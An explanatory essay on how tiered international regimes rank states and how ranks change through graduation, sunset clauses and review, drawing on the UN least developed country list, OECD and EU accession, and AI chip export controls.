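# Graduation, sunset clauses and review in tiered international regimes

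## How states are ranked and how ranks change

An international regime is a set of treaties, organisations and shared rules that governs how states act in a field such as trade, nuclear material or banking. Many regimes sort states into ranks with different rights or duties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states count as nuclear-weapon states and every other party has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives developing countries later deadlines. The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, and many richer states let in goods from those countries without tariffs.

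These rankings coexist with a norm of equality. *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system* notes that the UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of all members, and that a later UN resolution spelled this out as equal rights and duties. A low-ranked state can therefore appeal to a principle that high-ranked states have also endorsed.

A regime that gives some states less than others usually still depends on the lower-ranked states to report data, admit inspectors, police their own companies and stop diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a user or country not authorised to have them. Stronger states can force some of this, but Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, argues that coercion breeds resentment and resistance even where it works, and that an order resting mainly on force needs heavy surveillance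 and gets little obedience when the enforcer is not watching. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that cooperation tends to work less well without the voluntary participation of weaker states, and that veto rights and exit clauses help to secure it. A tiered regime can offer an exit, but it can hardly offer each state a veto over its own rank, since few states would then remain in a tier that restricts them.

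Designers of a tiered regime can also let states earn a higher rank, set a date for the ranking to expire, or have each placement rechecked at intervals. Whether any of these makes a low rank easier to accept is an open question, and it matters for the regime's survival as well as for fairness. According to *Stratification gone awry*, tiered membership in international organisations can be highly unstable because the lower tiers press constantly for change.

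### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A class of states that share the same rights, limits or duties under a regime | The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Promotion | A move to a tier with more access or rights | Colombia joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, in 2020 |
| Demotion | A move to a tier with less access or more restrictions | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, put South Africa on its "grey list" of states under closer monitoring in 2023 |
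| Graduation | Leaving a tier because set criteria are met | Bhutan left the least developed category in 2023 |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a measure on a set date unless it is renewed | Under World Trade Organization rules, a duty on goods sold abroad below their normal price ends after five years unless the importing state finds grounds to keep it |
| Sunset review | An inquiry, before a measure expires, into whether it should continue | The importing state's inquiry into whether that duty is still needed |
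| Reviewable placement | A state's tier is rechecked against criteria at set times and can change | A UN committee rechecks the least developed countries every three years |

Graduation is sometimes a promotion that brings a state more access, but it can also end special help, so a government may dread it. A sunset clause ends a restriction for every state it covered, while a review changes one state's placement at a time and keeps the ranking in place. Promotion often comes with conditionality, which means that a state receives a benefit only after making specified changes. The European Union, for instance, requires candidates to reform their laws before it admits them.

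### Two kinds of lower tier

Some lower tiers restrict the states in them. A country on the FATF grey list wants to get off it, because the listing can make foreign banks wary of doing business with it. Other lower tiers give states special help, and those states often want to stay in them.

Bangladesh has been on the list of least developed countries since 1975. By the UN's 2024 review it had passed the thresholds for leaving on all three measures: income, human assets (health and education) and economic vulnerability. But in February 2026 its government asked for more time. Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* explains the request: 73 per cent of the country's exports benefit from preferences reserved for the category, and without them exporters faced the prospect of an average tariff of 12.5 per cent. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly moved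 the departure of Bangladesh and Nepal from 24 November 2026 to 24 November 2029. *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reported that the decision was made by voice vote and that no state spoke against the Bangladeshi request. Both governments had argued that meeting the thresholds did not make them ready to lose the benefits, according to Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029*.

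Evidence from tiers that grant benefits does not carry over directly to tiers that impose restrictions. A tariff saving is enough to explain why a state stays quietly in a category that provides it, so the state's silence is not evidence that a route out made the rank more tolerable. States also welcome the end of a restriction but lose from the end of a preference, so a slow review that would anger a restricted state suits one that receives preferences. A government that wants to leave a restricted tier has reason to overstate its progress, while one that wants to keep its preferences has reason to emphasize its weaknesses.

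The risks to others differ as well. If the General Assembly keeps Bangladesh on the list three years too long, importing states forgo some tariff revenue and rival exporters face stiffer competition. If a security regime promotes a state too early, controlled technology may pass through that state to a third country, and nobody can recall it. The easy passage of the October resolution is therefore weak evidence of how states would treat a request to leave a restricted tier early. Evidence about procedure does carry over, namely whether reviews take place on time, whether the criteria stay the same, and whether the deciding body follows them.

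The two kinds overlap somewhat, since a label can be unwelcome even when it brings money. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have each met the criteria for least developed status and declined it, questioning the UN's data, according to Wikipedia's *Least developed countries*.

### Five questions for every regime

Regimes that look alike on paper can treat a low-ranked state very differently in practice. Five questions bring out most of the difference.

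1. Who writes the criteria?
2. Who decides on a state's rank?
3. Does meeting the criteria compel a decision?
4. What happens if nobody decides?
5. Can the deciding body move a state back?

The ranking rules for the least developed country category are unusually well documented. The criteria come from the Committee for Development Policy, whose 24 members serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates of their governments. The committee has revised the criteria repeatedly since 1971 and resets the thresholds at each review, every three years, so they can change while a country is working to meet them. It limits this uncertainty by following the principle, set out in the United Nations' *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category*, that refinements should not call recent decisions into question. A state would want at least that assurance before undertaking costly reforms.

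The committee makes recommendations, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses them, and the General Assembly, where the ranked states sit and vote, makes the decisions. By contrast, one government can draw up an export-control list alone, and the listed countries have no vote on it.

To leave the least developed country (LDC) category, a country must normally reach the thresholds on two of the three measures at two successive reviews, but the United Nations' *LDC Graduation* states that the criteria are not applied automatically. At the 2024 review, the United Nations committee recommended Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal for graduation and put off its decision on the Comoros and Myanmar until 2027. The Assembly's decision that year covered Cambodia and Senegal, but not Djibouti. In the case of Bangladesh, the committee held that the country's recent political transition deserved consideration,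 even though domestic political change is not a ground for delay under the committee's framework. Such discretion is common in international organisations. Christina Davis, in a book reviewed in D+C's *What geopolitics have to do with golf clubs*, calls them "discriminatory clubs" because they rarely follow set rules on whom they let in or keep out.

The default rule determines what happens to a restriction or a rank if the deciding body reaches no decision. In the least developed category, inaction leaves a country on the list with its benefits intact until the Assembly sets a departure date. After that, inaction takes the country off. Bangladesh and Nepal needed a positive vote to stay, and they got it less than four weeks before the deadline. In a restricted tier, a default of "no change" works against the country because it keeps the restriction in place, and any single member able to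 block a decision can keep it there indefinitely. A sunset clause ends the restriction unless those who want it to continue secure a decision to extend it.

The committee has deliberately made leaving the category harder than entering it, so that a bad harvest or a good year for exports does not move countries in and out. A country enters only if the committee finds once that it meets all three criteria and its government agrees. It leaves after two successive findings and usually a three-year preparatory period, whether or not it consents. The committee applies the criteria to all UN members in developing regions, so a graduate could in principle qualify again, though none had returned to the list by April 2024. Demotion is a harder problem in restricted tiers. The threat of it can hold a promoted state to its promises, but a rank that one government can withdraw overnight is worth less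 to the state that worked for it. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the rule also includes a mechanism for adding destinations, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

### What counts as acceptance

Outsiders can observe five kinds of conduct that bear on a state's acceptance of its rank: whether it joins the regime, complies with it, protests, leaves, or builds an alternative. They cannot directly observe whether its government thinks the rank is fair.

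Compliance is the most commonly cited sign of legitimacy and the easiest to misread. Hurd distinguishes three reasons a state may obey a rule: it fears punishment, it calculates that obedience pays, or it regards the rule as legitimate. By legitimate he means that the state itself believes the rule ought to be obeyed, whether or not outsiders think the rule is just. All three motives produce the same outward act. A state that tightens its banking laws to get off the grey list may think the listing was deserved, or may think it was outrageous but need the foreign banks. Hurd argues that one could conclude very little from learning that states follow a given rule 70 per cent of the time, or even 98 per cent, without evidence of their motives. Thomas (2013) also distinguishes legitimacy from habit. A government may have complied for decades without ever considering whether the rule ought to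 be obeyed.

States that comply for different motives behave differently when circumstances change. On Hurd's account, a state that obeys out of fear lapses when enforcement weakens, and one that obeys out of self-interest stops when another option serves it better. A state that regards the rule as legitimate treats compliance as normal and has to convince itself to break the rule. Motives are therefore easiest to identify in periods when inspection slackened or a rival offer appeared. Hurd also suggests looking at the reasons states give, especially their excuses when they break a rule, and at whether others defend an institution in trouble. He concedes that none of these methods is conclusive, since governments have good reason to make their motives look better than they are.

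The other signs of whether states accept a ranking also need careful interpretation. Joining indicates acceptance only if a state could have refused, and a country that another government places on an export-control list never had that choice. Silence may reflect contentment, or a small state's judgement that complaining is too risky. A government that protests may dispute its own placement while accepting that ranks should exist. An appeal or a better review might satisfy that government, but not one that objects to the ranking itself. Leaving is a clearer signal, though many states stay because they have no alternative. Building an alternative takes the most effort and is therefore the hardest sign of objection to dismiss, even if pride or commercial ambition may have prompted it as much as resentment.

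### AI chips and compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Customers can also rent this capacity from abroad. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments find chips easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy: large clusters are detectable, a seller can withhold a physical object, quantities are measurable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. Control over supply lets a government favour some countries over others. When the United States announced its since-rescinded three-tier system in January 2025, the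 commerce secretary said the aim was to keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Low-ranked states could build an alternative source of supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that countries could eventually make their own chips, and control through the present supply chain would then no longer be possible.

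## Why a chance of promotion or an end date might make a lower tier acceptable

A state in a restricted tier can put up with its rank, protest against it, or look elsewhere for what the regime withholds. Those who favour promotion expect a government with a real prospect of moving up to put up with its rank.

1. A government judges its rank partly by the rank it expects to hold later.
2. When comparable states win promotion, it comes to expect promotion too.
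3. That expectation outweighs its resentment at being behind.
4. Therefore a state will accept a tier that others are leaving more readily than a tier that nobody leaves.

### Waiting for one's turn

The reasoning comes from Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, which asked why people in fast-growing poor countries often tolerated widening gaps between themselves and the newly rich. It compared the poor to a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel with both lanes heading the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, taking it as a sign that the jam is clearing. If only the other lane keeps moving, the driver suspects foul play and may cross the line illegally. This kind of tolerance depends on the expectation of advancing later. It can run out simply because time passes, without any new injury,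 so rulers may get no warning. Turkey, whose candidacy for the European Union has stalled, might be one state where tolerance runs out in this way.

Hirschman and Rothschild's evidence is suggestive. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half the residents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten said it had hardly changed. Yet most said industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, pointing to jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. The American army in the Second World War is a case closer to rank. Promotion was far more common in the Air Corps than in the Military Police, but a 1944 survey found more frustration over promotion in the Air Corps. Hirschman and Rothschild guessed that a survey earlier in the war, before the airmen reached their ceilings, would have found the reverse, which would fit the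 pattern of hope followed by grievance.

Rothschild's appendix puts the reversal into an equation. One group's income grows while the other's stands still, and the well-being W of the group left behind changes over time t:

W(t) = W(0) + (β + γηe^(−ht)) × gt

Here g is the growth rate of the other group's income, γ is the weight people put on their own future, η is the strength of their initial hope, and h is the speed at which that hope fades. The term β is how they feel about the others' success in itself, which is negative if they are envious. Well-being rises at first if β + γη is above zero, meaning that envy is weaker than hope.

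In the equation, well-being without envy (β = 0) peaks at t = 1/h and then falls back towards its starting level. If h is 0.2 a year, the peak comes after five years. If envy is half as strong as the initial hope, the peak comes after about 19 months, and after three and a half years people are worse off than at the start and their well-being is still falling. The growth rate g affects the size of these changes but not their timing. For a tiered regime, this would mean that promoting other states faster does not keep the remaining states patient for longer unless it also keeps their hope from fading. The figures are only illustrations, since nobody can measure h for a government.

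The second premise, that one state's promotion raises another's hopes, holds only if those left behind can see themselves in those who advance. When one ethnic or religious group gets all the gains, the others conclude almost at once that it is exploiting them. By analogy, if every promoted state is a military ally of the leading power, a non-aligned state learns little about its own chances.

Hirschman and Rothschild thought that the effect works well when people attribute others' advances to luck and hardly at all when they suspect favouritism. They argued that when one central authority makes the decisions, people will see either favouritism or merit. A government that writes its own export-control list is such an authority, so it has to convince other countries that it ranks them on merit, and publishing its criteria is an obvious way to try. Even then, the reaction is hard to predict,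 because those who failed on merit may defer to the winners, envy them or work harder.

Another group's advance can also frighten people who believe there is a fixed amount to share, because they take it as a sign that they will lose out. This is a serious limit in security matters, where a government that sees a rival gain access to sensitive technology may have good reason to feel less safe, even if the criteria are fair.

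### What a 2 per cent chance does

An experiment in social psychology provides some of the best evidence for the argument for promotion, and also the result that is hardest to reconcile with it. Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam (1990), in *Responding to Membership in a Disadvantaged Group*, placed students in a low-status group and gave them a test that could admit them to a high-status group with better rewards. They then told all the students that they had not got in. The entry rule varied between conditions. In the open condition, anyone who reached the passing mark could enter. In two others, a quota limited entry to 30 per cent or 2 per cent, and in the closed condition nobody from the low-status group could enter.

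Participants could accept the result, ask for a retest for themselves or the whole group, or protest outside the rules, either alone or by urging the others to join. They leaned towards acceptance or an individual retest when entry was open, but favoured collective protest outside the rules when it was closed. Under the quotas, even at 2 per cent, they still preferred to act alone, although many were plainly unhappy and wanted to protest. Those who believed they had only just missed the mark were more inclined to act individually than those who had missed it by a long way.

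A 2 per cent quota does not offer a fair chance of promotion. *Collective action* (Zaal, 2012) calls such arrangements "token systems", in which status depends partly on merit and partly on group membership, so a few people rise while the group as a whole stays at a disadvantage. If the result carries over to states, whoever sets a ranking could quieten organised opposition by occasionally promoting a state, without making the ranking fairer.

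Those who are promoted may not speak up for those left behind. In *Success under tokenism*, Wright and Taylor (1999) studied participants who had won entry under highly restricted conditions. The participants recognised the injustice but supported only acceptance and individual action within the rules. Similarly, a promoted state might be best placed to criticise the criteria but have the least reason to organise against them.

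Zaal told 88 female students at Leiden University that their team of four had lost the first round of an anagram contest. Some were told that the winning team would admit the best individual scorer, and others that it would admit nobody. When a place was on offer, participants motivated mainly by gains were more inclined to work for themselves than those motivated mainly by avoiding losses. With no place on offer, this difference in motivation had no significant effect. Even with a place on offer, neither type's plotted average rose above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not generally abandon their team. The study measured only stated intentions, and the prize was an evening's entertainment, but the results suggest that a token opening divides a group more than it pacifies it. Governments that see a restriction mainly as a threat may be the least impressed by such an opening.

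The chance to advance may also affect how lower-ranked members protest. According to *Qualified support for normative vs. non-normative protest*, disadvantaged groups are more likely to protest within the rules where their status can improve and to break the rules where it cannot. Protest within the rules would be better for a regime that relies on those members for inspections and customs checks, because a state that appeals against its rank is still cooperating, unlike one that helps smugglers.

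### From people to states

In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) applied this line of psychology to rising powers. If the top group looks permeable, or open to outsiders, a state will tend to imitate its members and seek admission. If the group looks closed, the state may compete with it, especially if the hierarchy also seems illegitimate or unstable. If the hierarchy is closed but secure, the state may instead seek prestige in another field. For example, a power without military parity might turn to diplomacy or culture. They drew on China and Russia after the Cold War, and argued that both would contribute more to international governance if the United States recognised their standing.

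In *Lost in Translation* (2017), Ward objected that the original theory of mobility is about individuals who leave a low-status group for a higher one, whereas a state that tries to raise its own standing is a group improving its position. Larson and Shevchenko replied in 2019 that he had misunderstood the theory. The dispute matters less for tiered regimes, because there the tier is the group and the state is a member that can leave it by winning promotion.

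Other differences are harder to overcome. A student decides alone and waits an hour, while a state has ministries, companies and voters who want different things, and its government may change before promotion arrives. Hirschman and Rothschild noted that hope matters less to people who heavily discount the future, as a minister facing an election next year may well do. The students were also strangers with no other group to turn to. States in a lower tier have known one another for decades, meet in blocs and can sometimes find another supplier, so they can act collectively more easily than the students could. But each also has separate business with the leading power, which gives it a reason to bargain alone.

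Timing may be the most important gap. The experiment recorded reactions soon after a single rejection, but according to the tunnel argument, people are patient at first and lose patience later. A 2 per cent chance might therefore keep a tier's members quiet in the first years and anger them in the tenth, and an experiment done in one sitting can't rule that out.

### Agreements with an end date

The case for a sunset clause rests on uncertainty.

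1. When states agree to a rule, they cannot be sure how its costs and benefits will fall.
2. A permanent rule may lock in a bad result, while a temporary one limits the damage.
3. A state that dislikes risk may accept a limited loss where it would refuse an unlimited one.
4. Therefore an end date can win consent that a permanent rule would not.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) formally models states that would gain from cooperating but do not know how an agreement will divide the gains. They can sign for a limited period, learn from experience and then renegotiate. They weigh the cost of renegotiating against the risk of being stuck with a bad division. A limited term is more attractive when uncertainty about the division is greater, and less attractive when renegotiation costs are higher or background noise makes the agreement's own effects hard to detect.

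Suppose a treaty yields 10 units a year, split 8 to 2, and neither party knows which share it will get, so each expects 5 a year on average. If the treaty is permanent, the unlucky party gets 2 every year. If the parties instead agree to renegotiate after five years and then settle on an even split, the worst outcome is five years at 2 followed by 5 a year. The average is the same before the cost of the talks, but a cautious government will find the second treaty much easier to sign.

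In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the idea on a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Limited terms were common, and states facing more uncertainty were more likely to use them. Her main case in the earlier article was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years and was extended indefinitely by its parties in 1995.

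The model fits restricted tiers imperfectly. In the model, states sign by choice and any of them might lose, whereas a state in a restricted tier may have had no say and knows from the first day that it will get less. This weakens the first premise, but the second still holds, since a known loss is also easier to bear when it ends. Renegotiation may also favour the stronger side. If the restriction has held back a state's industry for five years, that state may be in a weaker position than before, and the stronger side may be able to renew on its own terms, so much depends on the default rule.

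### Objections and replies

**The criteria can change.** A state might spend years on reforms only to find that the threshold has risen. In the terms of Rothschild's equation, moving the threshold makes hope fade faster for every state that sees it happen. The usual remedy is to freeze the criteria for states already working towards them, or at least to give notice of a change and reasons for it. Treating states this way may have some value in itself. Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014), writing about employees, draw on research in which people who felt fairly treated, and hence respected, were more willing to accept an institution's policies. This supports making placement reviewable, but courteous hearings that never change a rank would be another kind of tokenism. Freezing a threshold also has a drawback where technology moves quickly, because a limit that made sense when a state began its reforms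 may be obsolete when it finishes them.

**Conditions can be a form of coercion**, even when promotion in return for reform sounds like an offer a state is free to turn down. Nozick (1969), in *Coercion*, distinguished offers from threats by whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off than in the normal or morally expected course of events. The distinction therefore depends on the state's starting point. If a state had no claim to the technology, conditional access improves its position. If it had been buying the technology freely until the regime took it away, conditional access looks more like a demand for something in return for undoing a harm. Defenders of conditionality answer that some conditions help make access safe, such as customs inspections when the worry is diversion. This is a good answer for conditions tied to the risk, but it does not cover a demand for a vote at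 the United Nations or for a trade concession.

**A promised end date can encourage states to delay reform.** Suppose that reform imposes a burden of 6 units on a state and promotion brings a benefit of 2 units a year. Reform is worthwhile with five years left on the restriction, when it brings 10 units, but not with two years left, when it brings only 4. An end date can therefore undercut a promotion scheme in the same regime, and the effect grows as the date approaches. Doubt about the date weakens the incentive to wait. If, with two years left, there is an even chance of a five-year renewal, reform brings an expected 9 units and is worthwhile again. Yet the same doubt makes the end date less reassuring. Waiting does little harm if the restriction was only meant to gain time, but it does more if the restriction was meant to bring about reform, because the restriction may then end for a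 state that has changed nothing.

**Easy promotion weakens a restriction meant for security.** A state near the threshold has a strong incentive to look safe until it obtains the restricted goods. Regimes can respond by promoting in stages, with small quantities first and larger ones after a record of good conduct, and by keeping the power to demote. Neither measure helps much once knowledge or equipment has passed to someone else. Strict criteria keep risky states out, but may allow so few promotions that the others stop expecting their turn. Loosening the criteria sustains that expectation but leads to more mistaken promotions. The experiment with the 2 per cent quota supports strict criteria to some extent, since it suggests that even a very small opening can hold off collective protest for a while. The tunnel argument gives reason to doubt that this calm will last, which matters most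 in a regime that will need the same states' cooperation ten years later.

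## Earning entry to the OECD and the European Union

For decades, countries have been able to earn membership of the OECD and the European Union by meeting conditions, though any single member can block their admission. Both organisations' records show what governments will do to join, and how they behave when they meet the conditions and are still not admitted. A state outside the OECD has no vote on its standards and lacks an endorsement that investors notice. Staying outside the EU is a greater disadvantage, because the state lacks full access to the EU market, most EU funds and any vote on rules that its exporters have to follow anyway.

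### The route into the OECD

An OECD candidacy begins with a political choice by the organization's Council, where every member has a seat. The Council weighs prospective members against four criteria from a 2004 OECD review: like-mindedness, being a "significant player", mutual benefit and global considerations. Unlike the income test for least developed countries, these criteria have no thresholds, so a government cannot work out for itself whether it qualifies.

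If the Council opens talks, it then adopts a roadmap, which sets the terms of entry. The roadmap that the OECD (2024) adopted for Indonesia lays down this sequence:

1. Indonesia submits an initial memorandum comparing its laws and policies with every OECD legal instrument that binds or guides all members.
2. Twenty-six committees and working groups review the country, on subjects from bribery and tax to fisheries and steel. OECD staff write a background report for each, and the committees question Indonesian officials, sometimes over several rounds.
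3. Each committee lists the laws and practices that Indonesia must change before the review can end.
4. When a committee is satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion. The Council receives all the opinions as one package.
5. Indonesia submits a final statement accepting the obligations of membership.
6. The Council decides, by unanimity, whether to invite Indonesia to join.
7. Indonesia signs an accession agreement, ratifies it and deposits the papers with the French government. It becomes a member that day.

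The Council does not have to issue the invitation even if every opinion is favourable. It may consider any other relevant information, including the candidate's conduct in other international bodies, and may change the roadmap during the process. Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD* explains that members can also attach more political terms. Under the roadmap, bilateral issues "should not be an impediment", but every member keeps its vote, so a government with a private grievance can still refuse and give another reason.

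The candidate pays for the staff time, missions and meetings that its application requires. In return, its officials attend committee meetings and see the documents before it joins, but they leave for confidential sessions and take no part in decisions.

### Colombia, Costa Rica and Russia

Colombia took just under seven years to join the OECD. The OECD Council opened talks in May 2013 and invited Colombia to join in May 2018, and Colombia completed ratification in April 2020. Costa Rica began talks in April 2015, was invited in May 2020 and joined a year later. During the process, it strengthened its competition authority and made companies liable for bribery. Neither country could have forced a vote, but no member used its veto.

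The OECD Council opened accession talks with Russia in 2007, together with Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia. The other four had all joined by the end of 2010. Russia was still under review when it annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the Council postponed the process. The Council ended it on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Russia's OECD application failed because of its conduct towards Ukraine, and favourable committee opinions on tax or competition could not have changed that. The postponement in 2014 had no end date, so the application remained suspended by default until the OECD terminated it in 2022. The prospect of membership evidently did not restrain Moscow in 2014, although few people would have expected it to matter much compared with Crimea.

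### The candidates in 2026

Eight countries were in the process of joining the OECD in mid-2026. According to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, the Council adopted roadmaps for Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in June 2022, for Argentina and Indonesia in March 2024, and for Thailand in July 2024. Romania had received 18 of its 25 formal opinions by January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval*. In May, Bulgaria's government hoped for an invitation by the end of the year, provided that parliament passed a package of laws by July, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*.

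Indonesia wants to join the OECD in 2028. Its coordinating minister for the economy, Airlangga Hartarto, said on 25 November 2026 that the government had finished about 80 per cent of 25 sections of the process, according to Okezone's *Demi Gabung OECD, RI Revisi 3 Undang-Undang Sekaligus* (2026). It still has to revise its laws on corruption, competition and statistics. Thailand has brought its target forward from 2030 to 2028. Thai PBS World's *Thailand on track for 2028 OECD entry, says PM* reports that the prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said in November the country had cleared the first round of assessment without conditions and was waiting for written confirmation.

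These are the candidates' own accounts, and both governments have promised their voters a date for joining. The OECD sets no deadline, and the pace depends on how quickly a candidate supplies information and changes its laws.

The candidates show little sign of resenting the wait, because a government that wants the reforms for their own sake loses little if it is never admitted. Archanun Kophaiboon, an economist quoted in CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls*, said that Thailand had long discussed regulatory reform with limited progress, and that the bid is partly a way to force it through. A Thai foreign ministry official, quoted in Bangkok Post's *Thailand eyes OECD membership by 2030* (2025), said that the country would gain from the process whether or not it joined. Countries may even lose something by joining, since the United States has proposed OECD membership as a test for ending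 developing countries' privileges in trade law. The OECD is therefore better evidence of how to run a review than of whether a chance of promotion reconciles states to a low rank.

### The route into the European Union

In 1993 EU leaders meeting in Copenhagen set the membership criteria that still apply. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU, and it must be able to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders added that the EU's own capacity to absorb new members, which candidates cannot control, would also count.

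Most of a candidate's work is adopting and applying the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law, which negotiators divide into 33 chapters on subjects such as taxation, food safety and the courts. The EU sets benchmarks, specific tasks that a candidate must complete before a chapter opens or closes. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, note that the benchmarks have become more detailed since the 2004 enlargement, above all on the rule of law. All closures are provisional until the whole negotiation ends, so the EU may return to a chapter if it needs to.

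The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses progress, but the member governments decide. Every government must agree to grant candidate status, start negotiations, open chapters and set an accession date (Baysan, *Taking Signals Seriously*). Each member state must then ratify the accession treaty. France must hold a referendum on it unless three-fifths of its parliamentarians agree to do without one.

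In 2020 the EU adopted a new method that groups the chapters into six clusters, each opened as a whole. The cluster on "fundamentals", which includes the courts, basic rights and public administration, opens first and closes last. The method also lets governments suspend the talks, reopen closed chapters or reduce funding if a candidate stalls or regresses. Suspending talks can be easier than advancing them. Turkey's 2005 negotiating framework, for example, lets a qualified majority suspend the talks but requires unanimity for progress.

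Clusters reduce the number of votes, but a candidate still needs up to 39 unanimous decisions from 27 governments during the talks, six to open the clusters and 33 to close the chapters. If each government independently blocked only one decision in a thousand, the candidate would have about a 35 per cent chance of finishing without a veto. Real vetoes are not independent, and many are eventually lifted, but it can still be common for candidates to face a veto even if each government very rarely uses one.

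### When the reward is worth the reforms

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier developed the best-known account of when such conditions work, the external incentives model, in the early 2000s. In the model, a government compares what it would gain from the EU's reward with what it would pay to meet the conditions, and complies if the gain is larger. The gain depends on how far the government believes that the reward will come. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier put this in words. As an inequality, it reads:

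p × B > C

Here B is the value of the reward to the government, p is the probability that the EU will deliver it once the government has met the conditions, and C is the domestic burden of meeting them. If membership is worth 100 units and the burden is 40, a government that puts the probability at 0.9 will reform, because the expected reward of 90 exceeds 40. With the same reward and burden, a government that puts the probability at 0.3 will not reform, because the expected reward is only 30.

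The same formula covers two further conditions in the model. The first is that a distant reward counts for less. If a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, membership in five years is worth about 53 units to the confident government, which is still enough to justify reform, but membership in 15 years is worth only about 19. The second is that the threat to withhold the reward must be credible. If the government thinks it has an even chance of getting in without reforming, perhaps because the EU needs it for strategic reasons, compliance raises its chances only from 0.5 to 0.9. With membership five years away, that improvement is worth about 24 units, so the government waits.

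The less the EU needs a country, the more credible its threat to keep that country out, but the less credible its promise to let it in. A regime that restricts technology would face the same difficulty, because the states it can most easily refuse have the least reason to expect promotion.

The costs in the model fall on the people in office. A minister is unlikely to lose an election over new food labelling rules but may go to prison if prosecutors are independent. *Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) compared Latvia, Turkey and Slovakia under its prime minister Vladimír Mečiar, and concluded that whether the EU's demands on democracy worked depended on their political cost to the government.

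### A statistical test

Baysan tested the role of credibility with data on 16 candidates from 1998 to 2009: the twelve countries that joined in 2004 and 2007, plus Croatia, Macedonia, Montenegro and Turkey. Baysan used the Commission's annual reports to score each country from 0 (no compliance) to 3 (full compliance) in each policy area, then averaged each country's scores for the year and took the logarithm of the average.

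The test measured credibility in two ways. A formal score rose in quarter-steps as a country advanced from pre-candidacy to an agreed accession date. An informal score measured support for enlargement in the party manifestos of Germany, France and the United Kingdom, weighted by each party's share of the vote. The preferred model also controlled for administrative capacity, income, public opinion, domestic veto players and the passage of time. It used 85 observations, each covering one country in one year.

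Both kinds of credibility were associated with higher compliance. A one-point rise on the formal scale raised compliance by 63 per cent, or about 13 per cent for each quarter-point. A one-point rise in support among the three large states raised it by about 4.5 per cent, or 18 per cent across the whole range in the sample. Neither public opinion in the EU nor the number of domestic veto players made a significant difference.

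Compliance was also lower after the 2004 enlargement, when many EU politicians had lost their enthusiasm for admitting more members. Baysan puts the drop at 38 per cent, but that figure strictly applies to a candidate country where nobody wants to join, because the drop shrinks as public support for membership grows. At 60 per cent support, the same estimates imply a drop of about 22 per cent.

These results fit the model, but they do not establish the direction of causation. Countries advance because they comply, and the Commission's reports both supply the compliance scores and inform the decision to let a country advance. The manifestos show attitudes to enlargement in general rather than to candidates such as Turkey or Macedonia. They also cover only the three largest states, but Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus have cast some of the most damaging vetoes. Because 13 of the 16 countries eventually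 joined, the sample contains few governments that waited a long time without being admitted.

### North Macedonia

North Macedonia, then called Macedonia, applied to join the EU in 2004 and became a candidate in 2005. It passed EU-related laws quickly, and the Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks. Greece blocked them from 2009 over an issue not mentioned in the Copenhagen criteria for membership: the country's name, which is also the name of a Greek region.

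Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that the country adopted EU rules more slowly from 2010. Adoption sped up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue with the Commission seemed likely to bypass the dispute, then slowed again. Meanwhile, Nikola Gruevski's government tightened its control over state institutions, as a wiretapping scandal revealed in 2015. The brief acceleration is good evidence for the model because the same government stood to lose much the same at home by adopting the rules throughout, and mainly its hopes of bypassing the dispute had changed.

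Macedonia's new government made an unusually large concession in 2018, when it agreed with Greece to rename the country North Macedonia. Parliament amended the constitution, and Greece lifted its veto. In October 2019 France blocked EU membership talks, arguing that the EU should first reform its enlargement method. The EU reformed the method and approved the talks in March 2020, but in November Bulgaria blocked them in a dispute over history and language. A compromise in July 2022 let negotiations begin formally, but tied the next step to another constitutional amendment, recognising Bulgarians as one of the country's peoples. The government elected in 2024 refused to make this change without guarantees against further demands.

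In the model, each new veto lowered the probability that the next concession would bring the reward. The order of the exchange made this worse, because the candidate had to change its name before it received anything and could hardly change it back when the next objection came. Any member could therefore wait for the candidate to meet one demand and then add its own.

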